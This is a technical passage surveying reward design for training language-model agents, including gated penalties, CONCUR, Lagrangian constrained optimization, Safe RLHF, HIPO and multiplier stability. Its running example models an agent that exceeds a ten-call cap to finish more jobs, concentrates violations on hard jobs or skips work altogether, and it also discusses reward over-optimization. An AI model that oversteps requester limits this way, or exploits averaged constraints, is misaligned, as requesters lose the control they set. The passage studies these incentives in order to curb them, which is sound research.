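When the task score is either 0 or 1, rewarding adherence only on success is the same as a gated penalty. The penalty is $S - 1$, which is −0.25 for a response of average length, and it applies only when the task score is 1. Under both rules, a failure gets a reward of 0 and a success gets 1 + (*S* − 1) = *S*.

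The two rules give different results when scores are graded. If the gate opens at 0.5 and two responses of average length score 0.49 and 0.51, the gate leaves the weaker response at 0.49 and cuts the better one to 0.26, which reverses their order. Multiplying gives 0.37 and 0.38, which keeps the order.

Li, Lou and colleagues tested this by training chat models on the graded scores of a reward model. They tried several thresholds for the gated penalty, and all ended with a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO. Responses also became shorter than the untrained model's. GR³ matched GRPO's task reward. They attribute the difference to the jump at the threshold. However, they set α = 0.00133 for chat, which would make the jump only about 0.001, so the jump may not fully explain the difference.

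The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and code, and of Qwen3-8B on chat, with average token counts in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
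| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

GR³ used 28% to 65% fewer tokens than GRPO and scored higher on every benchmark in the table except LiveCodeBench, where it was 0.8 points behind.

How a reward measures length matters as much as how it combines the terms. Li, Lou and colleagues also tested an earlier gated penalty that divides each response's distance from the average length by the group's standard deviation. After 800 training steps, the model scored 76.0% on MATH-500 with a weak penalty and 60.5% with a stronger one, compared with 88.7% for GR³ and 87.2% for GRPO. On easy problems, the responses are nearly the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and even one extra token brings a large penalty. The model learned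 to skip necessary steps. GR³ instead divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink toward zero.

Even with multiplication, GRPO makes the longer answers less likely in groups where every answer is correct, however small α is. Li, Lou and colleagues leave these groups out of the update. FrogNano's training leaves out any group whose runs all have the same task reward.

### When a gated score still overrides the main one

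Leng and colleagues built their method, CONCUR, around two gaps that a reverse gate leaves open. Their training mixture gives equal shares to four tasks, each with a main score between 0 and 1:

- For mathematics, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- For code, it is the share of unit tests passed.
- For instruction following, it is a weighted share of the criteria that a program can check.
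- For writing, it is a weighted share of the criteria that a judge model finds satisfied.

Each task also has a gated length reward, which is full up to a reference length and falls to zero at twice that length. Writing has a second gated term, the score of a reward model, which makes five gated terms in all. The gate follows a design by Bai and colleagues. A response keeps its full gated scores if its main score is at least one half. Otherwise, each gated score is capped at the main score.

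This gate does not rank two responses that both pass. A shorter story that meets 70% of the criteria can therefore beat a longer one that meets all of them. Leng and colleagues call this a departure against the order of the main score. The other departure happens when several responses have a perfect main score and only the secondary scores separate them, as in the group of eight correct answers whose tiny length difference decided the update.

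To measure the departures, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO and calculated what share of each secondary term's variation fell into each kind. For the length reward on writing tasks, the share that went against the main score's order rose from 29% in the first 20 steps to 60% in the last 20. A secondary score unrelated to the main one would have a share of about 75% in groups of eight. In mathematics, where the main score is yes-or-no, this share is always zero, but 19% of the length reward's variation was at the ceiling.

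### Moving the secondary scores into line

CONCUR starts from GDPO's standardized scores. In each group, it replaces the scores of each gated term with the closest set, by squared distance, that meets two conditions. A response with a higher main score can't have a lower secondary score, and responses with a perfect main score must have equal secondary scores. The calculation takes two steps:

1. Replace the secondary scores of all responses at the ceiling with their average.
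2. Sort the responses by main score. Wherever a response has a higher secondary score than the next one up, replace both scores with their average, and repeat until none are out of order.

Here is an invented group of four stories that all pass. Only the second is short enough to earn the length reward.

| Main score | Length reward | Length, standardized | GDPO sum | Length after CONCUR | CONCUR sum |
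|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.52 | −0.50 | −1.52 |
| 0.7 | 1 | +1.50 | +1.06 | +0.17 | −0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.35 | +0.17 | +0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.82 | +0.17 | +1.48 |

GDPO ranks the short story first, above the one that met every criterion. CONCUR also ranks the short story above the 0.6 story because of length, but not above the two better ones.

Leng and colleagues tested two variants. CONCUR-T always applies both conditions. CONCUR-A drops the ceiling condition for a secondary term if, among passing responses, that term agrees with the main score's ordering more often than it reverses it. CONCUR-A dropped the condition at almost every step for instruction following and for the reward-model score in writing, but kept it for mathematics and for the length of written answers.

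### Three models and 15 benchmarks

Leng and colleagues compared the two variants against GDPO, GDPO without any gated terms, and six other ways of computing advantages. Six of the 15 benchmarks are for mathematics, and each of the other tasks has three.

| Model | Benchmarks | GDPO | GDPO, no gated terms | CONCUR-T | CONCUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 41.3 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 49.5 |
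| | Writing | 62.3 | 57.0 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| | All 15 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 46.6 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| | Writing | 66.2 | 61.6 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| | All 15 | 58.4 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | 50.2 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| | Writing | 58.6 | 49.9 | 61.5 | 61.1 |
| | All 15 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

CONCUR kept most of the mathematics gain that came from dropping the gated terms, and it beat GDPO on writing, where dropping them had lowered the scores. Averaged over all 15 benchmarks, both CONCUR variants beat GDPO by more than four points, while the six other methods all stayed within three points of GDPO. Six of the 15 benchmarks are mathematics, which favors CONCUR somewhat. If the four tasks counted equally, CONCUR-T would lead GDPO by 3.6 to 5.0 points. CONCUR-T's lead over dropping the gated terms is smaller, at 1.3 to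 3.5 points on the 15-benchmark average.

Each condition improved a different task. A version with only the order condition raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on each model. Adding the ceiling condition raised mathematics scores by at least 6.6 more points. Halving the weight of every gated term helped mathematics far less than dropping the terms, because even a small weight determines the order of responses in a group where all are correct.

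The writing gains depend partly on which model judges them. The judge model that scored the writing benchmarks also supplied the main writing score during training. Under a second judge from another model family, CONCUR-T's lead over GDPO on writing shrank from 6.3 to 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, from 7.4 to 5.6 on Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 2.9 to 0.9 on OLMo-3-7B. On OLMo-3-7B, five of the other methods scored higher than both variants.

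Leng and colleagues note several other limits. They used one training mixture, in which four of the five gated terms reward length, and tried only one intermediate weight. The order condition has no margin, so a main score of 0.81 outranks 0.80 however large the difference on the secondary score. This rule is wrong for a developer who would accept a tiny loss in the main score for a big gain in the secondary score.

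The benchmarks also don't measure the preferences that the gated terms were meant to train. During training, the length reward of correct mathematics answers fell under both CONCUR variants, while it rose under GDPO on the two Qwen models. CONCUR improved mathematics largely by ignoring length among correct answers, which would be a loss for a user who cares about length.

Ignoring those differences would be worse for adherence to a limit. Suppose task success is a yes-or-no main score and staying within the ten-call cap is a gated secondary score. Safe completions and oversteps both have a perfect main score, so both variants of CONCUR would give them equal adherence scores, and the model would learn nothing about the cap from comparing them. A developer using CONCUR would have to keep adherence outside the gate or make it the main score.

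## Constrained optimization with an adjustable penalty

Before training starts, a weighted sum and a gate both fix how task success and intent adherence trade off. In constrained optimization, the developer instead sets a required result, for example that at least 90% of runs stay within the limit. To meet this requirement, the training program raises the penalty when too many runs break the limit and lowers it when the agent does better than required.

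### The problem and the multiplier

The developer picks a threshold τ, such as 0.9, and the training problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{adh}}] \ge \tau$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over training jobs and the runs policy π produces on them. If adherence is a yes-or-no score, its average is the share of runs that stay within the limit, so a threshold of 0.9 allows up to one run in ten to break it.

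The policy update needs one number per run and has no place for a "subject to". The standard way around this is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{task}}] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{adh}}] - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training maximizes $\mathcal{L}$ over policies and minimizes it over the multiplier λ. If a policy misses the threshold, the bracket is negative, and increasing λ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ as far as necessary. If a policy exceeds the threshold, the bracket is positive, and λ = 0 minimizes $\mathcal{L}$.

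One cycle of training has three steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of jobs, and the graders score each run for success and adherence.
2. Each run gets the reward $R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_t R_{\text{adh}}$, and the algorithm updates the policy as usual. The term −λτ is the same for every run, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean.
3. The program computes the batch's average adherence $\hat a$ and changes the multiplier, using a step size η:

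$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t - \eta\,(\hat a - \tau)\big)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the step size is 0.5 and the current multiplier is 0.2. If only 70% of the batch kept the limit, the multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1, to 0.3. If 96% of a later batch keep it, the multiplier falls by 0.03. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward breaches.

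Within a single cycle, the objective is the same weighted sum, with λ in place of *w*. But the developer no longer chooses the weight, and it can change from one cycle to the next.

### The ten-call agent with a 10% allowance

Suppose that up to 10% of runs may exceed the ten-call cap, that all jobs are easy, and that the agent never slips by accident. An honest attempt finishes 50% of easy jobs, and exceeding the cap finishes 90%. If the agent exceeds the cap on a share *v* of its jobs, it finishes

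$$0.5\,(1-v) + 0.9\,v = 0.5 + 0.4\,v$$

so it does best by using the whole allowance. With *v* = 0.1, it finishes 54% of the jobs.

The multiplier settles at 0.4, the break-even weight. Below 0.4, exceeding the cap earns more than an honest attempt, so the agent exceeds it on every job, adherence drops under 90% and the multiplier rises. Above 0.4, the agent never exceeds the cap, adherence reaches 100% and the multiplier falls. At exactly 0.4 the two choices earn the same, and a mixture of one violation to nine honest attempts leaves the multiplier where it is. (In a real run it may swing around this point.)

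A fixed weight of 0.4 would not produce this mixture, since every mixture earns the same reward at a tie. The share of violations stays near 10% only because the multiplier responds to the measured adherence rate.

The settled multiplier also measures how much task success the agent would gain from a slightly looser limit. Here, raising the allowance by one percentage point would let the agent finish another 0.4 percentage points of its jobs. A developer can therefore watch the multiplier during training to see how much the limit reduces success at the margin.

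Now suppose half of the jobs are hard, and an honest attempt finishes only 5% of those. A violation then adds 0.85 to the expected success on a hard job, compared with 0.4 on an easy one. The agent may still break the cap on up to 10% of all jobs, so it does best by breaking it on 20% of the hard jobs and none of the easy ones.

| How the agent uses the allowance | Easy jobs finished | Hard jobs finished | All jobs finished |
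|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| 10% of each kind | 54% | 13.5% | 33.75% |
| All on hard jobs | 50% | 22% | 36% |

The multiplier reaches the last row without any information about which jobs are hard. When it is between 0.4 and 0.85, the agent respects the cap on easy jobs and exceeds it on every hard one, so half of all runs exceed the cap and the multiplier keeps rising. Above 0.85, no run exceeds the cap. The multiplier settles at 0.85, where exceeding the cap and making an honest attempt earn the same on a hard job.

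An average constraint therefore permits violations where they increase task reward the most. The training log shows the required 90% adherence, but all the violations fall on hard jobs, so a requester who sends only hard jobs sees the cap broken one time in five.

A developer can narrow this by setting separate constraints for easy and hard jobs, each with its own multiplier. The multipliers would settle at 0.4 and 0.85, and the agent would break the cap on 10% of each kind. This lowers success by 2.25 points. It also requires the developer to sort the jobs in advance, and within each group the violations would still be concentrated in the jobs that gain the most from them.

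### Averages, and limits that must hold in every run

Two papers brought the approach to language models in 2023. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximized helpfulness under a constraint on harm. Over three rounds of training, with new attack prompts added from the second round on, the share of replies that human reviewers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In GPT-4's evaluations, the adjustable penalty balanced the two goals better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, including moderate weights of 1 and 2. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues used a constraint to keep a model from raising its reward score past the point where the text still improves. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*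 (2025), their method requires the reward to reach that point and makes closeness to the original model the objective. Later work sought firmer guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance that the trained model meets its constraint, and aims for a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the threshold.

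Dai and colleagues first formulated the problem so that every possible reply to every prompt had to be harmless. They replaced this requirement with a constraint on the average because ordinary reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a property of all replies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also constrains an average, on the grounds that enforcing the limit on each reply would make the optimization brittle.

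Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem safety compensation. In their example, a model answers two prompts, one with a very safe reply (cost −10) and the other with an unsafe reply (cost 5). The average cost is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint that it be at most 0, although half the replies are unsafe. A graded cost makes the problem worse than in the ten-call example, because an especially cautious reply can lower the average enough to offset a harmful one.

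Safe RLHF's released model had an average cost of −12.5 in Peng and colleagues' test, far below the limit of 0, yet the cost model rated about 9% of its replies unsafe. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated about 49% unsafe. In another experiment by Peng and colleagues, training started from a model that already met the average constraint even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under that constraint did not improve safety.

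Their remedy, RePO, replaces the cost *C* of each reply with max(*C*, 0), so safe replies no longer earn credit for negative cost. The model trains on helpfulness alone for safe replies, and on a mixture of helpfulness and the penalty for unsafe ones. The penalty weight grows with the average excess cost of each batch, up to a ceiling, and never falls. The table gives the share of safe replies after training from two starting models.

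| Starting model and grader | Before training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

Average helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, rose slightly under RePO and fell under Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues read the comparison as a test of the max(*C*, 0) rule. That reading is doubtful for Alpaca-7B, because they compared their own model with one that Dai and colleagues had trained and released, and the two could differ in other ways. The cost model used for scoring also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's lower figures are more informative. Even by GPT-4's count, more than a quarter of the RePO replies were unsafe.

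For a yes-or-no limit such as the call cap, the rectified cost changes nothing. A breach costs 1 and a compliant run costs 0, so no run has any credit to give away, and demanding zero excess cost is the same as setting the threshold to 100%. This is where accidental slips matter. Suppose again that honest attempts exceed the cap by accident 10% of the time, and that half the jobs are hard. The best policy then depends on the threshold as follows:

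| Required adherence | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs finished | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | attempt all honestly | exceed the cap on 30%, skip the rest | 38.5% | 0.9 |
| 90% | attempt all honestly | exceed the cap on 10%, skip the rest | 29.5% | 0.9 |
| 95% | attempt all honestly | skip all | 25% | 0.9 to 5 |
| 98% | attempt 40% honestly, skip the rest | skip all | 10% | 5 |
| 100% | skip all | skip all | 0% | above 5 |

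The threshold gives much finer control than a fixed weight, which could only produce an agent that finishes 90%, 70%, 25% or none of the jobs. But it selects among mixtures of the same few ways of working. As with a fixed weight, the agent never makes an honest attempt at a hard job, whereas with the hard gate it honestly attempted every job.

In the last row, the agent occasionally fails to adhere. Each failure raises the multiplier, which can never fall because adherence can't exceed 100%. The multiplier rises until doing nothing is the best choice on every job, then stays there. A ceiling on the multiplier, like RePO's, prevents this, but a penalty stuck at its ceiling is a fixed weight. For a cap that must hold in every run, a program that blocks the eleventh call is still more dependable.

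### When the multiplier can find the best policy

The multiplier method solves a different problem from the original one, and the two can have different answers. For any fixed λ, let

$$d(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\,\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. A policy that meets the threshold has a non-negative bracket, so its Lagrangian is at least its success rate. It follows that *d*(λ) is never below $P^*$, the best success rate of any policy that meets the constraint. Each multiplier gives an upper bound on what the agent can achieve, and adjusting the multiplier lowers this bound as far as it will go. The distance that remains between the lowest bound and $P^*$ is the duality gap.

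In the example with half the jobs hard and no slips, the bound is 0.9 at λ = 0 and 0.54 at λ = 0.4. It falls to its minimum of 0.36 at λ = 0.85, then rises to 0.375 at λ = 1. The best policy that meets the constraint finishes 36% of the jobs, so the gap is zero.

The gap can be larger if the agent is not allowed to mix its choices. In the version with easy jobs only, an agent that must treat every job the same way cannot exceed the cap without breaking the constraint, so the best permitted policy finishes 50%. The lowest bound is still 0.54, so the gap is 0.04. During training, the multiplier would move up and down around 0.4 while the agent switched between always and never exceeding the cap.

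Constrained reinforcement learning in general has no such gap, a result that goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for a general class of policies. The proof relies on the fact that the behaviors of any two policies can be mixed in any proportion to give the behavior of a third, where behavior is measured by how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action. The trade-off curve between success and adherence therefore has no inward bends that a weighted objective would miss, even though the problem is not convex in the policy itself, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes.

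The theorem has conditions:

- All rewards are bounded.
- Some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.
- The search covers every possible policy.

A threshold of 100% violates Slater's condition, because no policy can exceed perfect adherence. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason for not treating their penalty as an ordinary multiplier. Strong duality also requires the environment to be known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the policy must do well under a range of possible environments and the duality gap is greater than zero. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment.

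A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so Paternain and colleagues bound the loss. If the network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, measured as the total difference in action probabilities in the worst situation, then the value $D_\theta^*$ that the multiplier method reaches satisfies

$$P^* \;\ge\; D_\theta^* \;\ge\; P^* - \big(B_0 + \lVert\lambda^*\rVert_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

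where $B_0$ bounds the main reward, $B$ bounds the constrained rewards, $\lVert\lambda^*\rVert_1$ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A larger multiplier or a longer horizon loosens the guarantee. For an undiscounted reward at the end of a run, γ is 1 and the bound as written no longer applies.

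Their convergence proof also requires the learning algorithm to bring the policy close to the maximum of the Lagrangian for each value of the multiplier, and any shortfall remains in the final error. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal and could cross a river by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one. The constraint was to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly at every multiplier, the gap vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly and only came near zero, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Making the policy's representation coarser widened the gap, and with a very coarse one the agent could not learn the task.

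Training a language model looks like the single-step version, but the step is usually even smaller. GRPO and related algorithms clip the update, so once a response's probability has changed by more than a set factor, that response no longer moves the policy further in the same direction. The algorithm then updates the multiplier from one noisy batch, long before the policy is close to optimal for the old value. A network also shares its parameters across all prompts, so learning to exceed the cap on one hard job can change what the model does on easy ones. And if the algorithm normalizes success and adherence separately, λ no longer equals the penalty for a breach, so the update no longer follows the Lagrangian. The method may still work in practice, but the evidence has to come from experiments, because the theorem does not cover the training that developers run.

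### HIPO: system prompts as the constraint

*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a conflict similar to the one between task success and a requester's limits. An application developer gives a language model standing instructions in a system prompt, and a user then asks for something that may go against them. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to act as a sixth-grade teacher who asks questions and never gives answers, and the user asks for the eight parts of speech. HIPO maximizes how well the reply serves the user while requiring average compliance with the system prompt to be at least 0.7.

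A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each reply for compliance and utility. For compliance, it is instructed to ignore the user's request, pick out up to three important requirements in the system prompt, and subtract points for violations from a starting score of 1. For utility, it ignores the system prompt and averages ratings of correctness, completeness, actionability and clarity. The training data are 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts, with another 200 for testing. The two prompts conflict in half of the pairs and are compatible in the other half.

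The training loop follows the cycle described above, with GRPO-style groups of four replies per prompt. HIPO standardizes the compliance and utility scores separately within each group, then adds them, weighting compliance by the multiplier. The multiplier starts at 2, is capped at 20, and is adjusted using a running average of compliance instead of a single group's score. A further penalty keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy.

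Chen and colleagues trained five models. For four of them, they also trained one version on compliance alone and one on utility alone. They did not do this for the largest, Qwen3-8B, because of computing costs. The table shows compliance, then utility, on the conflicting test prompts.

| Model | Before training | Compliance only | Utility only | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
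| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 / 0.27 | not run | not run | 0.70 / 0.72 |

Training on one signal alone lowered the other or left it about the same. HIPO raised both above their starting values on every model. Compared with training on utility alone, its utility was 0.08 to 0.19 lower and its compliance was 0.16 to 0.21 higher.

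Phi-3 ended at 0.68, below the threshold, and Llama and Qwen3-8B were slightly under 0.70 before rounding. These shortfalls could be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.04. They may also have occurred because the threshold applied to the average over the whole training mixture. All five models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on the compatible prompts. Phi-3 averaged about 0.71 over both kinds of prompt, which satisfies the constraint as Chen and colleagues wrote it, but its compliance was lower on the conflicting prompts, where a violation gains more utility.

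A mean score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of the replies comply. The judge's instructions set the usual deduction at 0.5 for a major violation and 0.1 for a minor one. If 40% of the replies were flawless and the other 60% each had one typical major violation, the mean would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. It would also be 0.7 if every reply had three typical minor violations. Chen and colleagues don't report how many replies complied fully, which a developer with a strict rule would want to know.

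The score also depends on the judge. Given the same instructions and the replies of the HIPO-trained Qwen3-1.7B, DeepSeek gave a mean compliance score of 0.71, GPT-4o 0.69, Qwen-Plus 0.58 and Claude 0.49. All four judges scored the HIPO-trained model higher than the untrained model on both measures. But GPT-4o rated the compliance-only model (0.57) slightly below the utility-only model (0.59), which suggests that some of what the compliance-only model had learned was specific to DeepSeek's way of scoring.

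Some of the improvement from training carried over to other tests. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a system prompt with safety rules and attacked it with prompts designed to get around them. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 30.6% before HIPO to 22.6% after. After HIPO, the model refused 8.6% of harmless requests, compared with 7.6% before training and 28.1% after supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

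The multiplier's path is harder to reconcile with the theory. It rose while compliance was under 0.7, then decayed to zero as compliance stabilized around the threshold. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to satisfy the constraint without a permanent penalty. At the solution of a constrained problem, however, a multiplier of zero means that the constraint does not reduce the achievable utility, so maximizing utility alone would also satisfy it, but their utility-only runs ended with a compliance of about 0.5 on conflicting prompts. More likely, training stopped before the two updates had balanced, and with more steps at λ = 0 compliance would have fallen and the multiplier would have risen again. They also cite Altman for the claim that the Lagrangian problem is equivalent to the original one, but their clipped, separately normalized updates on a finite network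 do not meet the conditions for that equivalence.

HIPO's experiments don't show whether the adjustable penalty was necessary. The six baselines are supervised fine-tuning, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, the two single-signal runs, and two methods that strengthen the model's attention to the system prompt. Neither these baselines nor the appendix includes a weighted sum or a gate. Chen and colleagues argue that a weighted sum can't express that one instruction outranks another, but they didn't test one. A fixed weight between the two single-signal extremes might have reached a similar balance, though finding it would have taken several training runs. Safe RLHF's comparison with seven fixed weights is better evidence on whether an adjustable penalty is needed, although it concerns harmful content and a single starting model.

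## Keeping the adjustable penalty stable

An adjustable penalty can oscillate instead of settling. The multiplier rises whenever a batch of runs falls short of the required adherence rate, but the agent needs several updates to change its behavior. By the time enough runs comply, the multiplier is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The multiplier then gradually falls until violations return.

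### Five cycles with the ten-call agent

This example again uses the version with only easy jobs, no accidental slips and a 10% allowance, where the multiplier should settle at 0.4. To model slow learning, the adherence rate changes in each cycle by the current multiplier minus 0.4, staying between 0 and 100%. A multiplier of 0.5 therefore adds 10 percentage points per cycle. Training starts with the multiplier already at 0.4, but only 70% of runs keep the cap. The program updates the multiplier as before, with a step size of 0.5.

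The table gives the multiplier and the adherence rate in each cycle under this rule and three variants.

| Cycle | Step 0.5 | Step 0.1 | Step 0.5, multiplier capped at 0.5 | Step 0.1 plus proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 70% | 0.40, 70% | 0.40, 70% | 0.40, 70% |
| 2 | 0.50, 70% | 0.42, 70% | 0.50, 70% | 0.52, 70% |
| 3 | 0.60, 80% | 0.44, 72% | 0.50, 80% | 0.54, 82% |
| 4 | 0.65, 100% | 0.46, 76% | 0.50, 90% | 0.49, 96% |
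| 5 | 0.60, 100% | 0.47, 82% | 0.50, 100% | 0.41, 100% |

With a step of 0.5, the multiplier overshoots even though it started at the right value. Adherence then stays at 100% until cycle 10, and the agent finishes fewer jobs than the allowance permits. The overshoot lasts this long because a perfect batch exceeds the threshold by only 0.1, which lowers the multiplier by only 0.05. The multiplier then falls below 0.4, and by cycle 15 adherence is down to 61%, lower than at the start. With a threshold of 99%, a perfect batch would lower the multiplier by only 0.005, so an overshoot would last about ten times as long.

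A step of 0.1 keeps the multiplier below 0.49, but adherence stays under 90% for six cycles instead of three and still drops to 74% later. The cap shortens the overcautious phase from seven cycles to four but doesn't prevent the drop to 61%. A cap below 0.4 would be worse, because the penalty could never enforce the limit.

The method in the last column adds half of the current shortfall to the multiplier. This raises the penalty at once when adherence is low and lowers it as soon as adherence recovers. Adherence reaches 90% around cycle 11 and stays close to that level.

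### Proportional and derivative terms

Engineers call a rule that adds up past errors integral control. A standard controller also has a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, apply all three to the multiplier:

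$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the violation rate minus the allowance, and $I$ is the running total of Δ, with $I$ kept from going below zero. The quantity ∂ is the increase in the violation rate since the previous batch, or zero if the rate fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term, and the ordinary multiplier update is the case where only $K_I$ is positive.

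The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the agent uses up its allowance. In cycle 11 of the ten-call example, the violation rate rises from 0 to 5%, which is still under 10%, so the ordinary rule lowers the multiplier from 0.30 to 0.275. With $K_D = 1$, the multiplier would rise to 0.325 instead.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves toward a goal and incurs a cost for touching hazards. With the integral term alone, the cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. Unlike in the ten-call example, a larger integral step made the oscillations smaller, but it lowered the task reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term reduced violations and kept the reward high over a wide range of step sizes.

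These experiments involved no language models, and violations during training matter less for an agent in a sandbox than for a physical robot. But oscillation still affects the final model, because its behavior depends on where in the cycle training stops. Convergence proofs offer limited help because, as Stooke and colleagues point out, they assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many violating versions of the policy during training.

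A large multiplier λ also makes the policy update larger, so Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. Dai and colleagues use the same divisor in Safe RLHF and estimate the average cost with a moving average over batches. Averaging reduces noise but adds delay, since the estimate still includes runs from older versions of the model.

When a limit must hold in every run, the ordinary update can only raise the multiplier. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) instead use a multiplier that rises with the average violation, shrinks by a fixed fraction after any batch without violations, and has a ceiling. They also apply a second penalty after normalization, so that dividing by the standard deviation can't weaken it. They trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that had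 to finish a trip with its battery near a target charge. It met the target in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for a standard method with a multiplier. The two methods differ in several other ways, so the multiplier rule may account for only part of the gain.

### Constrained GRPO: normalize before applying the multipliers

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues) studies how the multiplier interacts with GRPO's normalization, which makes each term's effective weight depend on all the others.

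In the earlier group of eight runs, one finished by breaking the limit and four others kept it without finishing. The effective weights were 1.03 for adherence and 0.68 for success. Doubling the multiplier on adherence from 1 to 2 changes them to 1.08 and 0.36, so adherence gains only about 5% while success loses almost half its weight. If the algorithm normalizes each term first, the same change raises the weight on adherence from 1 to 2 and leaves the weight on success at 1.

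Girgis and colleagues prove the general result for a fixed group of responses, where the multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. When the program adds the terms before normalizing, raising one multiplier takes weight from the other terms and also changes the standard deviation that divides all of them. The size of that change depends on how the constraint's score varies with the combined reward. When the program normalizes each term first, raising a multiplier only takes weight from the other terms.

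The shared divisor leaves the relative weights within a group unchanged, but it changes by a different factor in each group, which causes the problem across a batch. For example, if all eight runs in a group succeed and one breaks a limit, adding the penalty to the task reward before normalizing gives the violating run an advantage of about −2.65, whether the multiplier is 0.5 or 0.01. Lowering the multiplier therefore can't weaken the penalty in such groups. If the program normalizes the reward and penalty separately before adding them, a multiplier of 0.01 gives an advantage of only about −0.03.

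#### Gridworld

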